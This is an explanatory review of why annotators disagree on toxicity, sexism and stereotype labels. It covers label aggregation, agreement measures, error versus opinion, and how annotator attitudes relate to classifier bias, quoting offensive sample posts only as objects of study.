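# Annotator disagreement in toxicity and stereotype datasets, and what it shows about bias

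## What are toxicity and stereotype labels, and what counts as disagreement about them?

Toxicity and stereotype labels are judgements that people attach to pieces of text. Toxicity is an umbrella term for rude, abusive or hateful language. A stereotype is a generalised belief that links a social group to a trait or role, such as the belief that women cannot drive. Annotators (or raters), often crowdworkers paid a small fee per task, read each text and pick a category. Developers then use the labelled texts to train a classifier, a program that sorts new texts into the same categories.

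Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. AI developers use them to filter the text that language models learn from, and to grade what the models write. The best-known example is Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 research papers that use or study it. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

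All of this rests on the annotators' answers, and annotators often give different answers about the same text.

### From a tweet to a training label

EXIST is a series of research competitions on detecting sexism in social media. To build the 2023 dataset, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023, *Overview of EXIST 2023*) started with more than 400 English and Spanish expressions, many of them common in talk that belittles women or in posts that report sexism. They downloaded over eight million matching tweets, sampled across dates, kept at most one tweet per author and removed tweets under five words, which left 10,034. They gave each tweet to six annotators, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and selected to vary in gender and age.

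Two experts in gender issues wrote the guidelines, which told annotators to answer "yes" if a tweet was sexist, described a sexist situation or criticised sexist behaviour. A woman's complaint about a man groping her on the subway should therefore get a "yes". An annotator who forgot this and answered "no" would disagree with the others about what the question covers, even though they all agreed about what is sexist.

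Rosso, Taulé and colleagues' *FairTransNLP*, a project whose members help to run EXIST, gives the example of a tweet that tells women to "stop trying to understand football" and stick to what they are good at, "like fashion". Four of six annotators called it sexist. A dataset can store those six answers in three forms.

| Form | What the dataset records for the football tweet | What a user can no longer recover |
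|---|---|---|
| Hard label | sexist | that anyone disagreed |
| Soft label | sexist 0.67, not sexist 0.33 | who disagreed, and how many people voted |
| Disaggregated labels | six separate answers, four "yes" and two "no", each tied to one annotator | nothing about the votes |

Aggregation merges several answers into one, usually by majority vote. EXIST's hard label requires more than three votes out of six, so a three–three tie produces no label, and the organisers exclude those tweets when they score systems on hard labels. Their published counts imply that 856 of the 6,920 training tweets, about one in eight, are excluded this way.

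A soft label records the proportion of annotators who chose each label, but not how many annotators there were. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected labels from three native speakers for each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments. If two of the three call a comment sexist, its soft label is two-thirds, the same as the football tweet's, even though half as many people labelled it. In training, a hard label pushes the classifier towards full certainty that the tweet is sexist, whereas with the soft label the classifier does best by predicting 0.67.

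Researchers can use disaggregated labels to answer questions that they can't answer with either merged form. *Bilingual Sexism Classification* (2024) reports that the EXIST files include each annotator's identifier, gender, age group, ethnicity, level of education and country alongside that person's answers. With these, a researcher can check whether the people who said "no" have anything in common, or whether one of them says "no" to nearly everything. Some annotators do. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that among 348 annotators of EXIST's English tweets, the share of tweets that a person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. Each group of six annotators read a different batch of about 57 tweets, so some of that range comes from differences between the tweets, but probably not much.

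### What the labels mean

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators joined these two parts with "or". A rating form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) does much the same, counting a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise" somewhat likely to drive a user away. Under that wording, a rude joke that everyone in the thread enjoys counts as toxic, even though it doesn't meet the public definition. The second part of the definition is also questionable in itself. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. The same post drives some readers away and keeps others reading, so an annotator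 who has to predict whether "people" will leave must first decide which people to consider.

Toxicity is also wider than hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and a post can be either one without the other. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) includes a harmless test post that swears about mosquito bites and a racist but politely worded one that reads "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

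*Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines a stereotype as a belief about a group, prejudice as a negative feeling towards it, and discrimination as an action that disadvantages it. A stereotype can therefore be flattering. The paper's examples include "Asian people are good at math", and the guidelines in *StereoDetect* (2025) also count calling a whole community hardworking as a stereotype. An annotator who is looking for hostility will miss these stereotypes.

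Guidelines also differ in how they treat truth. Under the *StereoDetect* guidelines, a false statement can be neutral, such as a wrong claim about where Crimean Tatars come from, because the test is whether a statement overgeneralises or passes judgement. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) instead uses a series of questions, including whether the sentence names a social group and, if so, whether it reflects beliefs and expectations about that group or states facts. Anyone who thinks a stereotype is true will answer "facts", which counts against labelling the sentence a stereotype.

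Many stereotypes are never spelled out. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) opens with the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. Annotators had to name the targeted group and write out the implied belief in their own words. Two annotators can interpret such a remark differently before either has judged it.

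### Three ways to put the question

Even with a fixed definition, a dataset's makers can ask annotators for their own reaction, a guess about other people's reactions, or a judgment of whether the text meets the definition.

*Annotators with Attitudes* asked participants to rate how offensive and how racist each post seemed to them, and the researchers deliberately imposed no definition. Two people can answer this question differently without contradicting each other, since both may be reporting their reactions accurately. *Social Bias Frames* asked whether a post could be offensive to *anyone*. A narrower question would ask annotators to predict whether it would offend the target group, the people the text is about. An annotator who predicts offence is wrong if most members of the group would not be offended, whatever the annotator personally felt.

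Annotators have the least room for personal taste when a label is a ruling under a written policy. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators applied Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy, under which a direct attack on a protected group counts as hate, while abuse that targets no such group counts only as offensive. If two annotators disagree, either one has misapplied the policy or the policy has a gap.

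*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed, on average, 73.9% of the time. The second group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, was given detailed guidelines, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group was asked the same question as the second but was given only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time. The detailed guidelines therefore raised agreement, while the change of question alone did not. High agreement shows that annotators can apply the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one.

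Labels for rule violations can depend on the question annotators are asked. Researchers can ask directly whether an item breaks a rule, or ask whether it contains what the rule forbids and have a computer record a violation for every "yes". *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in four settings, with 2,000 items per setting and 20 people per item under each method. People found violations less often when asked directly whether the rule was broken. For online comments the average difference was under 8 percentage points, much smaller than for photographs of meals or dogs, and only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference.

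### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages flatter annotators, because people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept their own overall share of "yes" answers but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Röttger and colleagues' three groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 on it. The first group's score is low despite its 73.9% agreement because much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

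Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced data, in which few people label every item. It can also treat the difference between "toxic" and "very toxic" as smaller than the difference between "not toxic" and "very toxic".

Kappa and alpha can be low when one answer is rare, even if annotators agree on most items. Suppose two annotators label 100 items. Both say "yes" to 94, and they disagree on the other 6, with each saying "no" to three. Raw agreement is 94%. Each has said "yes" 97 times, so chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. Alpha is also about −0.03. If the 94 agreements were instead split evenly between "yes" and "no", chance agreement would fall to 0.50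 and kappa would rise to 0.88.

The low figure is justified because the two annotators in the skewed case never agreed on a "no", so the data don't show that they can recognise one together. But the figure depends on only six items, and relabelling one or two of them would change it substantially. Skew also affects real datasets. In *Social Bias Frames*, annotators agreed 94% of the time both on whether a post was lewd and on whether its author belonged to the group under discussion, but alpha was 0.62 for the first question and 0.17 for the second. Sap and colleagues attribute the lower alpha partly to the difficulty of the judgement and partly to skew, since only about 5% of answers to the second question were "yes". A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the share of each answer.

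An agreement coefficient also does not distinguish lapses in attention from differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues argue that when annotators give their personal reactions, the coefficient measures at best how subjective the task is, and that a low value is not evidence of poor data.

### Bias, and two ways to measure it in a classifier

Statistical bias is a systematic difference between labels or estimates and a reference value. Societal bias is the unjust treatment or representation of a social group.

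The demographic parity gap is a common measure of how differently a classifier treats two groups of texts. It is the difference between the rates at which the classifier labels texts in each group toxic. If a classifier flags 30 of 100 posts in African American English and 18 of 100 posts in other varieties of English, the gap is 12 percentage points. The gap is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing which posts really were toxic, but for the same reason it could reflect a difference in what the posts contain.

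The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of truly toxic texts that the classifier catches. Say it catches 32 of 40 toxic posts about women (80%) and 20 of 40 toxic posts about disabled people (50%). The gap is 30 points, and disabled people get less protection. This measure depends on which posts are truly toxic, and in practice the annotators decide that. Suppose ten of the missed posts about disabled people got only four of six votes for toxic, while every other post got at least five. If the dataset's makers start requiring five votes, those ten no longer count as toxic. The classifier now catches 20 of 30, and the gap shrinks to about 13 points, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

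### Noise or information

On the older view, the football tweet has one true label, and the two of six annotators in the minority got it wrong. Disagreement, on this view, is noise, and a majority vote removes most of it. Perspectivism is the view that differing labels can each be valid, and that data, models and evaluation should keep them. The older view persists partly out of habit. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, notes that annotation platforms were developed around a single label per item and that later systems kept the convention, although training on the full distribution of answers takes a one-line code change.

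The challenge goes back at least to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the text rather than annotator error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, list Aroyo and Welty's article among the early critiques of the idea that crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. By 2022 similar findings had accumulated under different names, so Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed a common term. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold, and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention. In 2023 Federico Cabitza and colleagues set out perspectivism as a formal position, with a weak and a strong version. As Sirotkina summarises them, the weak version accepts that annotators differ, and may give some more weight than others, but still ends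 with one label. The strong version keeps the answers separate and treats their whole distribution as the thing to study. Even the strong version applies only to matters of evaluation, not to factual questions such as whether a bill passed, which have one right answer however many annotators get it wrong.

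## Why do annotators disagree, and how much of it is error?

Keeping every annotator's label is worthwhile only if the labels record what people thought. Some labels are misclicks, or guesses by workers who never read the comment, so anyone deciding what to do with disagreement needs some idea of how much of it is error.

### The text, the task and the annotator

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to three sources: the text, the task and the annotator.

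A text can support several readings, or depend on context that annotators can't see. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads, includes the comment "Ah yes, stopping what is universally recognized as a crime is imperialism". Read alone, it could be mocking almost anyone. In the thread, the commenter is arguing with another user about whether Ukrainian refugees should join a Pride parade in Warsaw. The annotators saw the thread and settled on "non-toxic".

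Disagreement can come from the task itself, such as when its instructions leave cases open. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether quoting such language for educational purposes breaks it. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators vary more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions, and that fatigue and the order of items shift their answers.

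Annotators differ in knowledge and care, as well as in identity and attitudes. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes crowdworkers outside the United States who register as Americans to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand American expressions. Such a worker could miss a regional slur that a local reader would recognize.

These sources of disagreement interact. Annotators can easily judge whether a stream of swearing at a referee contains profanity, but they will find it hard to judge whether the swearing would drive people out of the discussion.

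Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which follows a pattern, from random variation, which doesn't. An annotator who marks all profanity as toxic varies systematically from one who tolerates it, while a misclick is random. Either kind can include both errors and legitimate judgments. Someone who misread the instructions will make the same mistake on every item, which is systematic error, while someone who can't decide about a borderline joke may vary randomly, saying "yes" one week and "no" the next, without having made a mistake either time.

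Zhang and colleagues make a distinction that is closer to the one between error and opinion. They call disagreement reducible if it would shrink once annotators had more context, time or relevant expertise, and irreducible if it would remain. The distinction is hard to apply because it requires collecting the labels again under better conditions.

### How often people contradict themselves

A simpler way to collect labels again is to ask the same people the same question twice, but researchers rarely report doing so. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that measured annotators' agreement with themselves. More than half were about machine translation, and one was about abusive language.

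They then ran their own experiment on four tasks. For each task, they took 50 items from an existing dataset, choosing ones on which the original annotators had disagreed heavily. They recruited 30 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific to label the items, then asked them to label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed both rounds of all four tasks.

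| Task | Agreement with own earlier label | Agreement with other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

When judging offence, two different people disagreed on 31.7% of items, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer on 25.6%. If everyone had the same leanings and their answers varied independently, two people would still disagree 25.6% of the time. Stable differences between people would then account for only about six of the 31.7 percentage points.

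That estimate rests on 16 annotators and applies to hard cases, because the researchers chose items that people had already disagreed on. The figure of a quarter includes honest wavering and real changes of mind as well as carelessness, so it is not an error rate.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate differences of opinion from other causes of disagreement by combining agreement between annotators with each annotator's consistency when labelling the same item again. If annotators disagree with each other but each sticks to their own answer, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They had trouble agreeing, with an agreement score of 0.26 for the offence items, and their final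 categories did not explain the annotators' agreement rates. The scheme may still be right, but this experiment does not support it.

### Sorting disagreements one at a time

Other researchers have read through disagreements and assigned a cause to each. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) used four causes: sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. According to Xu and Jurgens, the study found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

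Schouten and colleagues had three annotators per language label 2,918 Reddit comments across six languages. The annotators first judged whether a comment might be toxic. If it implied something toxic, they recorded whom the implication was about, whether it was negative, and whether it concerned behaviour, character or circumstances. Fleiss' kappa for toxicity averaged 0.42, ranging from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. For whether the implied claim was a stereotype, it averaged 0.03, barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement about implications came from the task design, because a comment can imply several things and each annotator chose the one that seemed most important.

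To find out what lay behind these figures, the three English annotators went back over 47 comments with each other's answers in view. Taking all their answers about a comment's implication together, Schouten and colleagues' percentages work out to these counts:

| How the three descriptions compared | Comments |
|---|---|
| Identical | 2 |
| Different only because of error | 3 |
| Different but compatible | 15 |
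| Different readings, each defensible | 17 |
| Not reducible to any of these | 10 |

One compatible case is a comment about whether an earthquake was God's punishment for President Erdoğan's religious policies. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks and the other two recorded criticism of Erdoğan or his government, and all three readings were right. In one of the ten irreducible cases, the writer wants antifa and the Proud Boys locked in one cell to fight it out. One annotator read this as wishing harm on both groups, and another read it as a claim that both behave badly.

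Another category covered disagreements that followed from an earlier disagreement. For example, if annotators disagree about whether a comment compares its target with anyone, they can't agree on who the other party is. Schouten and colleagues set aside 25 of the 47 comments for this reason when analysing disagreement about the other party.

Error alone explained the disagreement over just three comments, but the counts of mixed cases imply that it played a part in at least 10 and at most 23 of the 47.

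These figures probably understate the annotators' errors, because the annotators were judging their own work and had some reason to find their answers defensible. Schouten and colleagues also examined only comments on which all three annotators had already agreed about toxicity, so the figures can't show how much of the most basic disagreement, over what is toxic, comes from error.

### Guidelines that invite opinion, and guidelines that exclude it

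The meaning of a disagreement depends partly on how the dataset's makers instructed annotators. Röttger and colleagues call guidelines descriptive if they ask annotators for their own judgement, and prescriptive if they tell annotators to apply one stated rule. In their hate speech experiment, the question about personal feelings was descriptive, and the detailed guidelines that produced 93.7% agreement were prescriptive.

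Under descriptive guidelines, the dataset works like an opinion survey. Its makers can learn which posts divide people, but they can't tell whether a particular dissenting label reflects a belief or a mistake, because there is no correct answer to check it against. They also can't generalise from a few annotators to the public. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or hundreds of annotators per text, which few datasets have.

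Under prescriptive guidelines, the dataset's makers can fix the cause of a disagreement, whether it is a misapplied rule or a gap in the rules. If the 6.3% disagreement that remained in the experiment came entirely from independent slips, each annotator would have mislabelled roughly 3% of the posts. That figure leaves out shared mistakes, because annotators who misread a rule in the same way agree with each other.

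The experiment's third group had only a short definition of hate speech, and the posts its members disagreed on did not differ systematically from those the descriptive group disagreed on. People without detailed rules apparently fall back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators have not controlled how far annotators do this, so the labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule. Disagreement in such a dataset is very hard to interpret.

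Even with good guidelines, two annotators who disagree may have applied different rules or read the same rule differently. To distinguish these cases, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, information that most projects never collect.

### Inferring the rule each annotator applies

Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover annotators' rules from their labels alone. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke the chatbot, and the annotators had to judge whether its reply was safe, whatever the user had said.

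The researchers listed concepts that a conversation might contain, such as a false claim presented as true or a reply that changes the subject, and used a language model to mark which ones were present in each conversation. They then fitted an annotator model for each person, which predicts how that person would label a conversation. The model consists of rules such as "unsafe if A and B are both present" and predicts "safe" if no rule applies. Finally, they fitted the same kind of model to labels from safety experts and looked for rules that an annotator's model contained and the experts' model did not.

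They had first tested the method on language models acting as annotators. When they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the fitted models recovered the difference. Across five language models labelling one safety dataset, the rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels.

On the human labels, Oesterling and colleagues report three kinds of divergence:

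- **Misread task.** Some annotators called a conversation unsafe whenever the user was harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely.
- **Ambiguous rule.** Some objected to replies that dodged a harmful topic or asked a follow-up question about it. The experts' labels counted these as safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.
- **Different values.** In one conversation the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it.

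The method can show that an annotator reacts to a harmful user, but not why. An annotator who flags a friendly reply to an abusive user may have misread the task or may think friendliness condones the abuse. The researchers have to decide which explanation fits, and they acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is blurry, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values it reflects. The models also contain only reasons to call something unsafe, so they can't represent an annotator's reasons for leniency.

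Inattention is another possible explanation. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that quality checks had flagged 19 of the 123 DICES annotators as spammers, people who label without doing the task properly. Oesterling and colleagues describe the full pool of 123, so they may have inferred policies for some annotators who weren't following one.

### Telling error from opinion in practice

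Most dataset makers rely on simpler checks, such as repeating some items to catch people who answer carelessly. The right interval is hard to choose, because annotators may remember their first answer after a few minutes and may have learned something after a few weeks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, then labelled the same texts again after long practice. Krippendorff's alpha between each person's two sets of labels averaged only 0.442, but perfect self-agreement would have meant that nobody had improved. Repetition also can't expose consistent mistakes, so a worker who answers "no" to everything would pass.

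Written reasons can reveal such mistakes. EXIST's rules count reports of sexism as a "yes", so an annotator who explains a "no" by writing "she's only describing what he did" has forgotten the rule, while one who writes "it's just banter" has an opinion. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), which concerns whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own and other people's explanations held up. This takes much more time than labelling alone, and Oesterling and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Some workers also don't write their own reasons. The project described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) screened for pasted feedback and suspected AI-written answers, and removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks.

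An attention check is an item that tells the annotator which answer to select. People can spot these easily, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out, and then do the real task badly. Careful people sometimes fail them too, and when there are few checks, one slip can get them excluded. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments about immigrants, excluded one candidate who passed two of three checks. It excluded another, who had passed the checks, because their average kappa with the other annotators was only 0.13 on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That candidate may have misunderstood the question or simply seen the comments differently.

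Quality checks are most likely to remove dissenters when they use real toxicity items with a supposedly known answer. If that answer is open to dispute, an attentive annotator who disagrees with the researchers fails the check. The threat of losing pay can also suppress dissent among the annotators who stay. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes workers who set aside their own judgement and guess what the client wants.

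The remaining approach is to look for odd patterns across all of a person's labels. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) reports encouraging results from applying CrowdTruth to toxicity labels. CrowdTruth scores workers partly by their agreement with others. But the manual review behind those results covered 60 workers with very high or very low scores, who are the easiest to judge.

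Fleisig and colleagues tested three spammer filters on DICES and a survey of crowdworkers, two datasets that kept the answers of flagged spammers. The filters were CrowdTruth, one based on average kappa, and a statistical model of annotator error. They identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of annotators. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. In DICES, 4% is about five people, so at least 14 of the 19 flagged spammers would remain.

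The filters did badly because they treat unusual or erratic answers as signs of spam. Most of the people flagged as spammers labelled much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. A worker who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than a conscientious dissenter does. Both datasets relied on quality checks to identify spammers, so some of those people may also have been misjudged. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence from outside the labels, such as how long a person spends on the task.

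## Does disagreement expose prejudice in the annotators or knowledge the majority lacks?

Some annotators read the text carefully, understand the question and still disagree with the majority. If five people call a post harmless and a sixth calls it racist, the sixth may have recognised a coded insult that the others have never heard. If five call a post racist and the sixth calls it harmless, the sixth may share the prejudice that the post expresses. Both cases appear in the data as one label against five, so a researcher who has only the labels can't tell whether the dissenter is informed or prejudiced.

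### Why the average label can be the biased one

Dataset makers often call annotators who disagree with the majority "biased", whether the disagreement comes from prejudice or from knowledge the majority lacks. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that this confuses statistical bias with societal bias. If a project treats the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a post is about may understand its context better than the other annotators, in which case the average may be the societally biased label.

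If "racist" counts as 1 and "not racist" as 0, one "racist" vote among six gives an average of 0.17, which is 0.83 away from the dissenter's answer. If the project then recruits five more people who know the coded insult and also vote "racist", the average rises to 0.55, and the original dissenter is in the majority with the same answer. The average therefore depends on who signs up. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, are younger and more often white than the US population, and that projects rarely recruit people for their lived experience.

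An annotator's distance from the average label doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from prejudice or insight. A bigot among five fair-minded people can be as far from the average as an expert among five novices. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know something about the annotators besides their labels.

### Evidence of prejudice

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues recorded annotators' beliefs as well as their labels. They showed 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, the same 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people, five contained swear words but attacked nobody, and five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them. After rating the posts, participants answered questions about seven attitudes. One was racist beliefs, which included denial of racial inequality and resentment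 of minorities.

The table shows how strongly each attitude, and political leaning, correlated with ratings of the five anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
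| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in one "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Participants' ratings of how offensive the anti-Black posts were varied much less with their race than with their racist beliefs. Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations. In a sample with this racial make-up, that gap accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings, while racist beliefs account for about 26%. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were.

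The correlation between racist beliefs and lower racism ratings is partly built in, because one of the posts begins "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", and anyone who agrees will also score high on questions about denying racial inequality. The overlap still suggests that many of the people who saw little racism in the posts agreed with them. Free-speech principles alone are a weak alternative explanation, since a person can defend someone's right to post a racist remark and still call it racist. Supporters of free offensive speech also gave lower racism ratings, but the table takes each attitude separately, so it can't show how much of that is due to racist beliefs that the same people hold.

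In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with each post rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist.

The evidence on African American English (AAE) is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the first study, racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist, explaining less than 1% of the variation, and no significant correlation with rating them as offensive. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, though Sap and colleagues had expected them to. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. Racist beliefs were not linked to the racism ratings, and their link to the offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance.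 Some of those posts also contained swearing. Traditionalists and conservatives had objected more to posts with swearing in the first study, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to the profanity.

Still, conservatives' ratings don't look like a general reluctance to take offence, which should make them more lenient about everything. They were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing.

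On a different set of texts, conservatives were the ones who found more hate. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, and workers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14). The category included personal attacks on political figures, so it covered much more than racism. Only six of the workers called themselves conservative or very conservative, and the statistical tests treated roughly 3,000 labels as if each came from a different person, so the result needs repeating with more people. Still, it fits the idea that annotators react to whom a post attacks.

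### From stereotypes to classifier errors

If annotators' prejudices affect their labels, a classifier trained on those labels could learn them. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) investigated this possibility in three studies, reported in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*. They described stereotypes on two scales from psychology, warmth (how friendly and trustworthy people think a group is) and competence (how capable they think it is).

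The first study measured individual annotators' stereotypes by asking American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. 857 participants passed the quality checks, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans.

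For each extra point of competence that participants attributed to a group on the 8-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about that group as hate speech, or about 23% more across the whole scale. The odds that a participant disagreed with others about a group's posts also fell by about a quarter with each point. Warmth made no significant difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that novices protect the groups they respect and overlook attacks on the groups they don't. That fits the view that disagreement exposes prejudice, but the researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators disagreed heavily, so the effect may be smaller on clear cases.

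The second study used the full Gab dataset of 27,665 posts, which 18 trained annotators had labelled. The researchers had no questionnaire answers from these annotators, so they estimated society's stereotypes by measuring how close the word for each group was to words about warmth and competence in a language model built on Wikipedia. As in the first study, annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. But the majority labelled posts about low-competence groups as hate more often, the reverse of what the novices did.

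Davani and colleagues give two possible reasons for the extra hate labels. The trained annotators, mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Or Gab's users may attack those groups more, in which case the extra labels would be correct.

In the third study, they trained three kinds of classifier, each 100 times on a different random four-fifths of the same dataset, and counted the errors on the remaining posts. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned a group with low scores for warmth or competence. For the classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model, false alarms fell by about 20% for each extra point of competence. The simplest classifier, which used only word counts and no pretrained language model, showed the same pattern more weakly, so the bias can't come entirely from pretraining.

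These studies don't show that annotators' prejudice causes classifiers' errors. Only the first measured annotators' own stereotypes, and it found that annotators tended to miss hate against groups they saw as incompetent. A classifier that learned this habit should miss such hate too. But the links between stereotypes and missed hate differed in direction from one classifier to another, and the consistent error was false alarms. A classifier could learn to raise false alarms just from seeing a word such as "gay" mostly in hateful posts. The third study also counted any departure from the majority's label as an error, so if the majority misjudged posts about a group, a classifier that repeated the mistake would count as correct.

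In a pilot study, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' racism ratings. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of annotators low in such beliefs. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and it can't show where the system's scores came from.

### Evidence of knowledge

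The clearest examples of dissenters who knew more than the majority come from Chicago. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two community experts' labels for 1,851 tweets with images with those of two social work students, as part of developing a system to detect aggression and grief in tweets by young people with ties to gangs. A local violence-prevention organisation found the experts, a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there. Both experts were Black, while one student was Black and the other white.

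The students had training in the area's history and gang rivalries, a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and feedback on 100 practice posts. They still missed things the experts recognised. In one picture, an expert identified a handmade card as the kind prisoners send, and labelled the tweet as loss. Both experts recognised a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. The experts could also tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect.

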